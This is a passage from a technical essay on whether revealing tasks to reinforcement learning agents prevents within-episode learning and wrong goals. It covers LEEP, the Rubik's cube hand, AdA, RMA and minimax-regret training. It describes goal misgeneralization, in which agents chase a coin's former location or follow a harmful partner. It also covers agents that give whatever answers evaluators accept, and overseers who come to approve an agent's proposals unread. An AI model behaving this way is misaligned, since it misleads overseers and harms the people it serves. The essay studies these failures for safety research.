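where J_M(π) is the policy's expected return if M is correct. Ghosh and colleagues prove that this score equals the return to expect after training, provided that the probabilities assigned to each M before training were right.

This is a hidden task with M in place of the context c, so the argument about belief states applies again. What happens during an episode is evidence about M, and the best policy generally needs memory to use it. Premise 2 therefore holds in training, where the agent can learn what every display means. After training, though, the agent may need to learn within an episode, and the designer has removed the reward for that ability.

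### The cost of repeating a mistake

In their first experiment, Ghosh and colleagues showed an agent a small picture of a piece of clothing and had it guess the type. The agent lost 1 point for each wrong guess and had to guess again at the same picture. The episode ended when it guessed correctly. They trained the agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. When the agent's first guess about a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess at every step.

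A numerical example shows how expensive this can be. Suppose that, for a new picture, the training data support "shirt" with probability 0.7, "coat" with 0.2 and "dress" with 0.1. Later penalties count for less, by a factor of 0.9 per step. An agent that always guesses "shirt" is wrong 30% of the time, and then it pays at every step:

0.3 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 0.3 × 10 = 3

An agent that eliminates wrong labels guesses "shirt", then "coat", then "dress". It pays 1 if the answer is "coat" and 1.9 if it is "dress":

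0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.9 = 0.39

An agent without memory cannot eliminate labels, but it can vary its guesses at random. If it picks the correct label with probability x each time, its expected loss C satisfies C = (1 − x)(1 + 0.9C), which gives C = (1 − x)/(0.1 + 0.9x). The average loss is lowest, at about 1.26, when the agent guesses "shirt" with probability of about 0.59, "coat" with about 0.26 and "dress" with about 0.15. Random guessing therefore avoids about two-thirds of the loss that elimination would avoid.

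If the agent had only one guess, it should say "shirt" with or without memory, for an average loss of 0.3. The extra loss arises because reinforcement learning agents usually act many times in the same situation, so one misreading can spoil a whole episode. On familiar pictures, the first guess is always right, so the agent never needs elimination. Training on those pictures therefore does not favour elimination over repetition, just as training with a perfect light does not favour switching levers.

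Ghosh and colleagues compared the DQN agent with two variants that scored the same in training. One guessed at random after its first mistake and the other eliminated labels, and both did better on new pictures. The researchers wrote the elimination rule by hand and combined it with a trained image classifier. The DQN agent had no memory, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent with memory would have learned to eliminate labels by itself.

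A policy can also be the best one in almost every world that the training data allow and still do badly on average. Suppose that staying put earns nothing, while moving earns 1 point per step in 99% of the possible worlds and loses 199 points per step in the rest. Always moving is the best policy in 99% of these worlds, yet it loses an average of 1 point per step. Choosing at random loses half as much. The example follows a construction by Ghosh and colleagues, who use it to prove that no level of confidence short of certainty makes such a policy safe.

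Another of their constructions shows how memory can help an agent. Two worlds are equally likely. Action A earns 1 point in the first world and loses 2 in the second, action B does the reverse, and waiting earns nothing. An agent without memory can do no better than wait, even though waiting isn't the best action in either world. An agent with memory can try A once and learn which world it is in. It loses half a point on average in the trial, then earns 1 point on every remaining step, so it averages a total of 8.5 points over ten steps.

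### Reducing the cost without memory

Calculating P(M | D) is rarely possible for a realistic environment, so Ghosh and colleagues developed an approximation called LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP). It trains four policies, each on its own random sample of the training levels. The samples only partly overlap, so the policies may learn to respond differently to an unfamiliar scene. Their disagreement roughly measures how much the training data leave uncertain.

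LEEP combines the four policies by giving each action the highest probability that any of them gives it, then scaling the results so that they add up to 1:

π(a | s) = maxᵢ πᵢ(a | s) / Σ_a′ maxᵢ πᵢ(a′ | s)

For example, suppose one policy goes left with probability 0.9, another goes right with probability 0.8, and the other two fall in between. The combined policy goes left 53% of the time and right 47%. Where all four agree, it chooses the shared action as often as they do. During training, each policy is also penalized for differing from the combined policy, which discourages habits that work only on its own sample of levels.

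Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four Procgen games, with 200 training levels each. They compared it with PPO, the standard algorithm that LEEP uses to train its individual policies. LEEP scored higher on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish. When they cut the training levels in Maze to 50, PPO's score on new levels fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it started from. LEEP's score did not fall this way. In Maze and Heist, four policies without the penalty did better than PPO but not as well as LEEP, and averaging the four policies also worked worse than taking the highest probability.

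None of these policies has a memory, so LEEP's advantage does not come from learning within an episode. This supports the case for revealed tasks, because a designer can recover part of the lost performance by making the agent less decisive in unfamiliar scenes.

Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere is a poor substitute. For example, a maze might have ten forks in a row, with the exit at the end of either the all-left or the all-right path. A good policy without memory chooses at random at the first fork and then keeps to that side, so half its attempts succeed. If the agent also takes a wrong turn 10% of the time at each later fork, only ½ × 0.9⁹ ≈ 19% of attempts succeed. The agent has to be uncertain in the right places, and LEEP estimates those places from only four policies.

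### Agents trained on hidden variation

Other researchers wanted agents that adapt and, like Shen and colleagues in 2026, hid the conditions on purpose. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a recurrent network at OpenAI to control a five-fingered hand. Ordinary software worked out which moves would solve the cube, and the network had to carry them out. The network trained only in simulation, where properties such as gravity and the cube's size and mass varied, and it received none of these values. An automatic procedure widened the range of conditions as the network improved.

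The fairest test of the wider ranges used a simpler task: turning a block to one given position after another, up to 50 times. After equal training time, a network trained with the automatic procedure averaged 13.3 successes on the real hand, compared with 2.7 for one trained with ranges the researchers set manually. With longer training on a larger scale, the automatic procedure's average rose to 32. The researchers also reran a network from an earlier project that had once averaged 18.8 successes. This time it averaged only 4.0, presumably because the equipment had changed.

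The full cube was much harder. The best network, which had trained for months, completed a sequence of 43 turns and flips in 2 of 10 attempts and got at least halfway in 6. These attempts used a cube with built-in sensors. With cameras alone, the network got halfway in 2 of 10 attempts and never finished. A network trained with manual ranges for about two weeks never got halfway. Neither did one trained with the automatic procedure for the same time, so the length and scale of training also mattered.

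Akkaya and colleagues then looked for signs that the network was learning as it worked. In 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which took around 4 seconds each. The network slowed down and then sped up again when the researchers cleared its memory after the tenth flip, and also when they changed the physical conditions. When they disabled a joint of the hand from the start, the network kept improving over all 50 flips, although it never matched its performance with a working hand.

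A separate classifier could recover some of what the network had learned by reading its activations. At the start of an episode, the classifier did no better than chance at telling whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Within a few seconds, it was right more than 80% of the time. For the cube's mass, its accuracy reached only 50–60%, possibly because mass matters less to this task. This within-episode learning resembles measurement, in that the network estimates a few physical properties and adjusts its movements, so it gives little reason to suspect a general inner learner.

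In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) in a simulated 3D world where objects change according to rules. For example, when a yellow sphere and a black cube come close together, a purple cube might replace them. The agent always receives its goal, but depending on the task, it sees all the rules, parts of them, or only that a rule exists. It gets several attempts at each task and keeps its memory between them, so the whole series is one episode.

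The researchers tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator as the training tasks. It scored higher on more than 80% of them with more attempts. In one task where objects could be combined, it tried different pairs until it found the solution, then repeated that solution more efficiently. On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA improved at least as quickly over successive attempts as human players did. AdA's environment borrows from *Alchemy*, where agents in 2021 had barely beaten a random strategy.

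This ability did not make AdA worse on its first attempt, where it did as well as an agent trained only on single attempts. A designer who reveals every task therefore can't count on better first attempts in return for less adaptation. However, Bauer and colleagues don't separate the effect of the hidden rules from that of the visible ones, so their results don't show how well an agent would adapt if it had trained with all the rules visible.

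AdA's adaptability also had limits. It failed a task that people could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in its training world. When trained on episodes of at most six attempts, the agent stopped improving after about 13 attempts. Hidden training tasks made AdA better at handling new combinations of familiar elements, and a designer who reveals everything risks losing this ability. There is less evidence that hidden tasks prepare an agent for new kinds of situations.

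### Training on more revealed tasks

A defender of revealed tasks could answer the zookeeper problem by training the robot on more zoos. With enough maps in training, the robot would learn to read new ones reliably and would not need memory or a habit of checking windows. Ghosh and colleagues accept that enough training zoos would solve the problem.

AdA's results suggest that adding training tasks helps even when there are already hundreds of millions. Bauer and colleagues trained models of two sizes on a pool of 200 million tasks and on one of 25 billion. At both sizes, models trained on the larger pool scored higher on new tasks, and the bigger model gained more. Since both pools could include hidden rules, this is only indirect evidence about revealed tasks.

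More training makes misreadings rarer but doesn't reduce the loss from each one. In the clothing example, an agent that is wrong about only 1% of new pictures loses an average of 0.1 points per picture, but it still loses 10 points on each picture it gets wrong. That may be acceptable for sorting photographs, but it is less so for a machine that could repeat a dangerous action until someone stops it.

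Adding revealed tasks to make up for the lack of adaptation does not encourage learning within an episode, but it may substantially increase the pressure towards learned search, such as the planning found in agents trained on Sokoban. In the toy model by Hubinger and colleagues, run-time optimization becomes more worthwhile as the number of tasks that need different policies grows. Restricting the tasks would reduce that pressure but leave the agent less prepared for new conditions.

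Training on more fully revealed tasks also doesn't help when the information is missing altogether. On a real floor, a robot has to either do without a friction reading or infer the friction from how its feet slip.

### A separate module that infers the task

One way to supply the missing information is to train a policy on revealed tasks and add a second network that estimates what the display would have shown. In *RMA*, short for Rapid Motor Adaptation, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) used this method to train a four-legged robot. The simulation provided 17 numbers describing the conditions, including the load on the robot's back, the friction of the ground and the strength of each motor. An encoder compressed these into 8 numbers and passed them to the walking policy.

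The researchers then trained an adaptation module to estimate the 8 numbers from the robot's last half-second of movements and commands. For instance, if the robot commands a step and the leg moves less than expected, the load may be heavy or the motors weak. The simulator supplies the correct numbers, so the module can learn directly from its errors, without a reward. On the real robot, the correct numbers aren't available, so the module's estimates are used instead.

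Kumar and colleagues compared several designs in simulation, using slightly wider ranges of conditions than in training. The conditions changed at random about once every 100 steps.

| What the walking policy used | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The true conditions | 76.2% |
| The module's estimate of the 8 numbers | 73.5% |
| No information, after training without any | 62.4% |
| An estimate of the original physical conditions | 56.5% |
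| No estimate, after training with the true conditions | 52.1% |
| An estimate tuned on 40,000 samples from the new conditions | 41.7% |

This table shows the first drawback of revealing tasks. A policy trained with the conditions revealed lost 24 percentage points when it had to work without an estimate of them. It did worse than a policy that was never given the conditions and had learned a cautious gait that suits most of them. With the adaptation module, the loss was less than 3 points.

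The real robot also handled conditions outside its training. It carried up to 12 kg, equal to its own weight, but the load in training never exceeded 6 kg. It walked down the steps of a hiking trail in 70% of attempts, although its simulated training included no stairs. These tests were small, with five attempts for each indoor condition, and robots may have improved considerably since 2021.

A defender who adopts this method no longer tries to prevent within-episode learning. The module's estimate improves as evidence comes in, even though its weights stay fixed, and its own training task is hidden because it sees the movements but not the conditions. In return, the designer can confine the learning to one part of the system. The walking policy has no memory beyond the previous command, and the module cannot use anything that happened more than half a second ago. Reward shaped the 8-number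 code, but the module learned only to reproduce that code, so it had little opportunity to acquire a goal.

Another option is to let the robot practise in the new conditions and then adjust it, which would give auditors a definite change to inspect. Judging by the last row of the table, this is too slow when conditions keep changing. On a real robot, the practice could also cause damaging falls.

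### Reading the module's estimate

Ideally, a designer could also see what the module has estimated. The 8 numbers are unlabeled but can still be informative. When the robot stepped onto an oily surface, two of them changed as its feet began to slip and stayed changed while the surface remained slippery. An observer could tell that the module had detected something, but would need further tests to find out what.

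Kumar and colleagues also tried a module that estimates the 17 physical conditions directly, producing estimates a person could read. The robot's success rate fell by 17 percentage points, to 56.5%. Different conditions can have the same effect on the robot's movements, so half a second of movement may not be enough to tell a heavy load from weak motors. The policy does not need to tell them apart if both require the same response.

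Readable labels worked better in the experiments by Humplik and colleagues, where the hidden task was something simpler, such as the location of a target. Their belief network learned to predict a description of the task and improved the agent's performance in most of their tests. In the game with a secret order of tiles, the researchers could display the network's probabilities for each tile in the order. After the agent found the first two tiles, the network predicted that the third would be next to the second, because consecutive tiles in the permitted orders were always neighbours.

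As a safeguard, this design has two gaps. The policy receives the activations from the layer just before the readable output, which contain more information than the output probabilities. The policy also usually has its own recurrent memory. It could therefore learn something during the episode that never appears in the readable output. Humplik and colleagues tried policies without memory, but in their lever and target-finding tests, these worked only if the belief network became useful quickly.

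A designer could close both gaps by passing only the readable probabilities to a policy without memory. The designer would then know all the information the policy received about the task, though not how it would respond. In the tile game, such a policy would probably do worse, because playing well also requires remembering which attempts have failed.

Other methods separate the two jobs without making the estimate readable. Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019) trained an inference network without task descriptions, using errors in the agent's predictions of future reward, in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*. This works even if nobody can describe how the tasks differ. But the network then represents whatever helps to predict reward, and its numbers have no agreed meaning. A separate module is therefore not enough to make an agent's conclusions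 visible, and having one matters less than what it learns to predict.

*Estimating Disentangled Belief about Hidden State and Hidden Task for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Akuzawa, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2021) divides an agent's estimate into one part for the task and another for the current state. In a game like poker, where the rules are known and the cards are hidden, a designer could use this division to let an agent track the cards while checking that its estimate of the rules stays the same. The researchers tested the method for its effect on performance, not as a safeguard, and left the errors in its estimates for later work.

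All these modules learn from a limited set of tasks, so they can have the zookeeper's problem themselves. Humplik and colleagues trained on 90% of the 704 possible tile orders, and their agents still did worse on the remaining 10%. In easier environments, 100 training tasks were usually enough. Task descriptions also worked better as labels than arbitrary task numbers, which don't indicate how one task resembles another.

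A module's errors can also go unnoticed, because its outputs cover only the conditions its designer thought to label. Kumar and colleagues' robot walked across a foam mattress, although its simulator contained no soft ground. The module had to represent the mattress with numbers it had learned on hard terrain. Those numbers were good enough for walking but would have misled anyone who took them as a description of the floor.

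## Wrong goals learned from visible tasks

A robot that slips on an oily floor and an agent that repeats the same wrong guess are both visibly failing. Premise 5 also has to cover goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that coincides with the intended one in training, then competently pursues it in new situations where the two differ.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) distinguish this failure from incompetence. In the new situation, the agent must still be capable of the intended task, which they provisionally take to mean that it could do the task well with a little extra training or prompting. Its behaviour must also fit some other goal and not the intended one. The definition concerns only behaviour, so the network need not represent a goal internally or search for ways to reach it.

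In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues calculated the probability that a path through a small grid came from a goal-directed agent. They compared how well the path fit an agent heading for some square with how well it fit a fixed routine that has no aim. The probability was 99.99% for a path that led to where the goal had been before the researchers moved it. It was about 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random when it started elsewhere.

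The training score doesn't show goal misgeneralization, as with the agent that learned to seek red things instead of doors. In use, such an agent moves as fluently as one that learned the right goal, without hesitating or getting stuck, though someone who knows where it should have gone can see the mistake. It can also do more harm than an incompetent agent, because it can use its skills to reach bad outcomes that an incompetent agent would reach only by accident.

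### The coin and the cheese

The best-known examples come from Langosco and colleagues' altered versions of Procgen games. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left and gets 10 points for reaching a coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this error. In a maze game, a mouse that had always found cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else.

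A middling score on the altered levels can hide the fact that an agent learned the wrong goal. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, describes a trained agent that got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Shah and colleagues found that their CoinRun agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible, so it had mostly been running into coins by chance.

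The agent's own prediction of its reward gives no warning either. Langosco and colleagues used a training method that includes a critic, a second component that learns to estimate future reward. The critic's estimate was highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. The critic also learned a different wrong goal from the policy, the component that chooses the agent's actions. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent went through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

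### Levels that distinguish two goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a policy that observes the whole level as well as the current state, so the task is fully revealed. This addresses the concern of a defender of revealed tasks who might suspect that the agents above couldn't see enough. Each level is one context in a contextual decision process. The main example is again a mouse in a maze, with the cheese usually in the top left corner. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner.

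They classify levels by whether pursuing the proxy can reduce the return on the true goal. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. For example, when the cheese is in the corner, the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese. In a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls more than a given amount C short of the best possible return on the true goal. Most mazes with the cheese away from the corner are distinguishing, because the mouse can go to the corner and stay there.

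Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and let β be their share after training. Let ε be the optimization slack, meaning how far below the best possible average return training may stop. Returns lie between 0 and 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, some policy has all of these properties:

- its average return in training is within ε of the best
- it pursues the proxy perfectly after training
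- its average return on the true goal after training is more than βC below the best

Suppose a simulated mouse trains on 10,000 mazes, 9,900 of which have the cheese in the corner, and earns 1 point for reaching the cheese, however long it takes. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.99 points per maze, while one that always finds the cheese averages 1. If training can stop once the average is within 0.01 of the best possible score, it could produce either mouse. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of later mazes, the corner-seeking mouse's average may fall to 0.1.

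The theorem shows that such a policy is possible, not that training is likely to find it. The theorem is still a problem for the proposal to reveal tasks, because it applies even when the task is fully revealed to the policy. The important factor is α, the share of levels that distinguish the two goals, and revealing the task doesn't change it. Restricting the tasks could make things worse. If a designer trains only on mazes with the cheese in the corner, α falls to zero, and even perfect optimization can't distinguish the two goals.

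An agent's own success can also create situations that distinguish the intended goal from the one it learned. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a fully visible grid where it had to collect apples and avoid monsters. It could also pick up shields, which gave no reward but destroyed any monster that hit the agent. Training episodes lasted 25 steps. Monsters were almost always present in them, so collecting shields made sense. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced grids without monsters and did not make this mistake.

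### Minimax regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to change what training optimizes. The regret of a policy π in a level c is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for that level:

G(π, c) = (best possible return in c) − (return of π in c)

Standard training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax-regret training aims to minimize the policy's largest regret on any level. In practice, another part of the training program, called the adversary, keeps choosing levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. The corner-seeking mouse has an average regret of only 0.01 in the training mix, but a regret of 1 in some mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The adversary would choose those mazes until the mouse learned to go to the cheese.

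They prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average return is within ε of the best achievable for every mix of levels. The proof depends on the policy seeing the level. A policy that sees each maze can take the best route through it, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore an average regret of at most ε over any mix of levels.

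The guarantee is weaker when the task is hidden. Suppose an agent gets one pull in the lever game and can't see which lever is rewarded. It minimizes its worst-case regret by choosing at random, which gives a regret of ½ whichever lever is rewarded. If the left lever is always rewarded after training, an agent that always pulls left gets 1, while the random agent gets ½ on average. Minimax regret permits this shortfall of ½ because no agent can guarantee a lower regret in the worst case. When the rewarded lever is lit, an agent can avoid all regret, so the permitted shortfall is zero, apart from ε.

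The designer doesn't have to know the proxy goal in advance, but the agent must be able to train in levels that distinguish it from the intended goal, and the reward there must be correct. The reward may be wrong when the designer can't see what happened. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider systems that answer questions about facts their developers can't observe. They prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. An agent that gives the answers its evaluators would accept may do as well in training as one that reports its beliefs. Revealing the whole task to the agent doesn't solve this, because the designer is the one who lacks information.

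### Where the remedy worked and failed

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds with mazes of 13 × 13 squares. Their networks had no memory and saw the whole grid. The first world was the maze with cheese in the corner. In the second, the cheese usually lay on a dish, so the mouse might learn to seek the dish. In the third, the mouse earned points by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so a mouse that hoarded keys did almost as well as possible. The distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so hoarding keys wasted time.

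With standard training, agents learned the wrong goal in the corner and key mazes unless about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In the dish maze, 1% was enough to prevent this. Agents that learned the wrong goal were not incompetent, since they still did well in ordinary levels and pursued the proxy effectively in distinguishing ones.

The regret-based methods usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. They stored the levels where the agent seemed to fall furthest short of the best possible score and trained on them repeatedly. In the corner maze, all of these methods avoided the wrong goal when 1% of the levels supplied to them were distinguishing. The most flexible method, ACCEL, also made altered copies of the stored levels. When given the exact best score for every level, it was robust in all three worlds, even if only one supplied level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

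Exact best scores are rarely available outside such small worlds, so the practical version estimated the best possible score in a level as the highest score the agent had achieved there. In the maze with keys and chests, ACCEL with these estimates did worse than standard training. Suppose the best possible score in a level is 2.5, the agent currently averages 1, and its highest score so far is 1.2. The estimated regret is 0.2 when the true regret is 1.5, so the method may discard a level that would correct the agent.

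The methods also failed when the supply contained no distinguishing levels and the alterations couldn't create any. ACCEL overcame this problem in the corner maze when the researchers let it move the cheese to any square. But someone first had to make the cheese's position changeable, so the method doesn't help a designer who never thinks of moving it.

Training on the levels with the lowest scores worked much worse than training on those with the highest regret. In the corner maze, often around 80% of the levels this method stored were mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. No policy can score in such a maze, so the agent learns nothing from it. Longer standard training helped only a little. In the dish maze, it eventually corrected the goal when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing. When the share was lower, 1.5 billion steps of standard training achieved less than most regret-based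 methods did in 200 million.

These experiments don't show how common the problem is. The researchers encoded the dish six times in the mouse's input to make the mouse more likely to learn it as a goal. Shah and colleagues likewise acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization.

### Goals that outlast their training

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) is a larger study of which goals agents learn, whether or not those goals are mistakes. Brown and Young trained 298 agents to reach objects in 8 × 8 mazes. Each agent saw a picture of the whole maze and trained on one goal object, such as a red cross, or on two in succession. Some mazes also contained a distractor that earned no reward. The network had no recurrent layer, so it had no memory.

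Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. The tests covered all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including colours and shapes that had never been goals. Training did not determine what an agent should do when faced with, for example, a green ring and a black plus sign, so it might have wandered about or chosen at random.

Instead, most agents had fairly consistent preferences. Brown and Young used three-quarters of each agent's choices to give every object a score for that agent, similar to a chess rating. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. This measures how consistent an agent's choices are with one another. Predicting them from the agent's training history alone is harder, and the model built to do so was right in 87.7% or 79.0% of cases, depending on whether the calculation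 included episodes where the agent reached neither object.

Goals from early training often persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second round of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and left its preference for the new feature weaker than it would otherwise have been.

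Their model explains this by treating an object's value to the agent as the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training raises the value of the goal object to a fixed level, then stops. Suppose that level is 1.4, and that all features start at zero and are equally easy to notice, so colour and shape share any increase equally.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
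|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Red cross only | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

At the start of the second round, the red cross is already worth 0.7 because it is red. Training only has to add another 0.7, so the cross shape gains 0.35 instead of 0.7. Diamonds keep their value because none appear in this round. The agent would now prefer a red diamond, worth 1.75, to the red cross it was just trained to reach, worth 1.4. Its training score wouldn't show this preference, because the cross always appeared alone.

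In the real agents, shape usually mattered more than colour, and the cross mattered most. A version of the model that used only the last round of training did clearly worse, with 77.3% or 71.7% of predictions correct. A version that included both goals but left out their order did almost as well as the full model. Brown and Young used one type of network in one kind of maze and trained each agent only once, so other systems may behave differently.

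The study matters to the proposal mainly because it shows that an agent can pursue a goal coherently without learning during an episode. These agents could not learn this way, yet they quite consistently pursued some objects over others, including objects that had never earned them a reward. Removing an agent's memory, the surest way to prevent such learning, would therefore not prevent it from pursuing a wrong goal.

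This is another problem for premise 4, but it is not evidence of mesa-optimization, because a collection of habits could produce the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization. However, networks can learn to plan in fully visible puzzles, so a single agent could well have both a wrong goal and the ability to search for ways to reach it.

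### Whether learning during the episode helps

Revealing tasks does not prevent wrong goals. Agents trained on hidden tasks might do better, because they learn to respond to evidence and so might notice when their rewards stop coming.

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that could learn during an episode. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed at random between episodes and that it couldn't see at the start. It earned a reward for each correct sphere, lost reward for each wrong one, and received its past rewards as an input. In training, a partner sometimes accompanied it and visited the spheres in the right order, but could disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner, remember the order and continue alone.

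In the test, the researchers replaced the partner with one that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent still moved skilfully around the obstacles, but it kept following the partner and collecting penalties, and did far worse than a policy that moves at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. That failure is obvious, and it does relatively little damage because an agent that does nothing usually scores 0 or 1, whereas following the bad partner leads to a large negative score.

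The agent had the evidence it needed to correct itself, but the partner was always right in training, so the agent was never rewarded for using that evidence against the partner. Every training task gave zero probability to a penalty for following the partner. When such a penalty occurs, the formula for updating the agent's belief becomes zero divided by zero, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the agent should do. Its response depends on how the network happens to generalize.

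This agent's developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners, so that it would learn to follow only reliable ones. This would probably help, but it would make the partner's reliability another hidden fact that the agent must work out during the episode. Training would then reward more of the within-episode learning that fully revealed tasks are meant to prevent. In CoinRun, by contrast, the designer can correct the goal by moving the coin, without hiding anything.

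Revealing the order of the spheres might also have avoided the problem, because an agent that can read the order doesn't need a partner. But the agent might still learn to follow the partner if that were easier than reading the display, and no experiment seems to have compared the two versions. Memory alone doesn't prevent the problem, since the CoinRun agents that Shah and colleagues trained had memory and still learned to run to the end of the level, as did the memoryless agents that Langosco and colleagues trained.

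### Noticing the error and asking for help

The failures described so far differ in what an observer would see.

| Failure | What an observer sees | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill, as when the agent's view is upside down | The agent gets stuck | Watching it |
| Wrong goal in a visible task, as in CoinRun | A fluent run to the wrong place | Checking whether it got the coin, or testing it with the coin moved |
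| Wrong goal in a hidden task, as with the harmful partner | A fluent tour of the spheres in the wrong order | Monitoring its rewards, or testing it with unreliable partners |
| Wrong conclusion during the episode, as when lucky rewards favour the worse lever | Confident pulls of that lever | Reading its estimate of the task, or recording rewards for longer |

The outcome of a visible task is easier to check because an observer can see both the coin and the agent running past it. In a hidden task, the observer, like the agent, may not know the right order of the spheres. Monitoring rewards can help, but many systems stop receiving rewards after training.

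Testing before use can expose a wrong goal if someone thinks of the right test. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a woman's social life. She usually met friends in restaurants, so the assistant might have learned to book restaurants rather than to arrange meetings she would like. The absence of a pandemic was one of many conditions that stayed the same during training. If only 20 such conditions seemed relevant, testing a change in each one separately would take 20 tests, and testing every pair of changes would take another 190.

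An agent might instead recognise that a situation is unfamiliar and ask for help. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping many of the policies that fit the training data and deferring to a person when those policies disagree. In CoinRun, one policy might head for the coin and another for the end wall, and they would disagree as soon as the coin and the wall were in different places. LEEP, the four-policy method that Ghosh and colleagues tested, already measures this kind of disagreement but uses it to make the agent less decisive.

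This works only if the policies learn different goals. Suppose each has a 90% chance of learning to run to the end of the level. If the chances are independent, all four will learn this goal 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time, and none will flag the mistake. The true probability could be higher, because Langosco and colleagues saw the same kind of wrong goal in repeated training runs with different random starting points. The designer would have to push the policies towards different explanations of the reward, not just train several copies.

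Too much disagreement is also a problem, because an agent that asks for help whenever the policies disagree may ask almost constantly. Averaging the policies reduces how often it asks, but the result then depends heavily on how likely the designer considered each explanation beforehand.

Another approach is to detect unfamiliar input directly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention 2024 work by Trinh and colleagues on agents that detect unfamiliar situations and can accept a penalty to ask an expert for the best action. Such a detector has to distinguish changes that matter from those that don't. Every new CoinRun level looks different from the training levels, but usually only the position of the coin matters. Suppose the coin has moved in 10 of 1,000 new levels, and a detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the others. It raises 9 useful alarms and about 50 false ones. That may be acceptable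 if a wrong goal would do serious harm, but people who must answer 50 unnecessary questions may start to approve whatever the agent proposes.

If an agent without memory asks an expert for help, it can follow the advice for one step, but at the next step it can't recall having asked. Unless the advice stays on the screen, the agent may have to ask again at every step of a long episode. An agent with memory could ask once and use the answer for the rest of the episode, but training it to do so would reward learning within an episode. A designer who wants to avoid that could display the expert's answer until the episode ends, in effect making it part of a revealed task.

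## Revealed and hidden tasks in language models

A language model first learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous amount of text. Developers then train it further by reinforcement learning, on tasks such as repairing a program or answering a medical question. A prompt usually describes each of these tasks, and developers could seemingly apply the proposal easily by writing the rules and grading criteria into every prompt, but by this stage the model has already trained on a huge family of hidden tasks while learning to predict text.

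### Predicting text is a hidden task

A document that begins with "Add the flour and" could be a recipe, a parody of one or a language exercise, and each would continue differently. The writer's subject, style and purpose stay roughly the same throughout the document, but nothing states them in full. A model that works them out from the first sentences will predict the later ones better. Text prediction therefore rewards within-episode learning for the same reason that unlit levers do. In language models, researchers call this in-context learning.

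Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, study a version of the problem that is simple enough to solve. There are K words and D topics, and each topic is a fixed set of probabilities for the K words. Each document has one randomly chosen topic, which supplies all its words independently. The predictor sees the words but not the topic. If it has stored all D topics, it can hold a belief over them, update that belief by Bayes' rule after each word and average the topics' forecasts. If the topic is new, the best it can do is count. After t words, of which C were "flour", its forecast that the next word is "flour" should be

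(C + 1) / (t + K)

When the vocabulary is only "rain" and "sun", this is the counting rule from the weather example. A predictor that knows the topics adapts to the document by locating a known task, and needs only about log D words to recognise the right topic. The counting predictor adapts by learning a new task. It needs at least about K words before its forecasts become useful, but it works on topics that never appeared in training.

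Removing memory is the surest safeguard for a small agent, but it is not an option for language models. Most are transformers, which have no recurrent memory but can use all the earlier text at every step. A designer could remove that access only by giving the model one word at a time, and the model could then predict very little.

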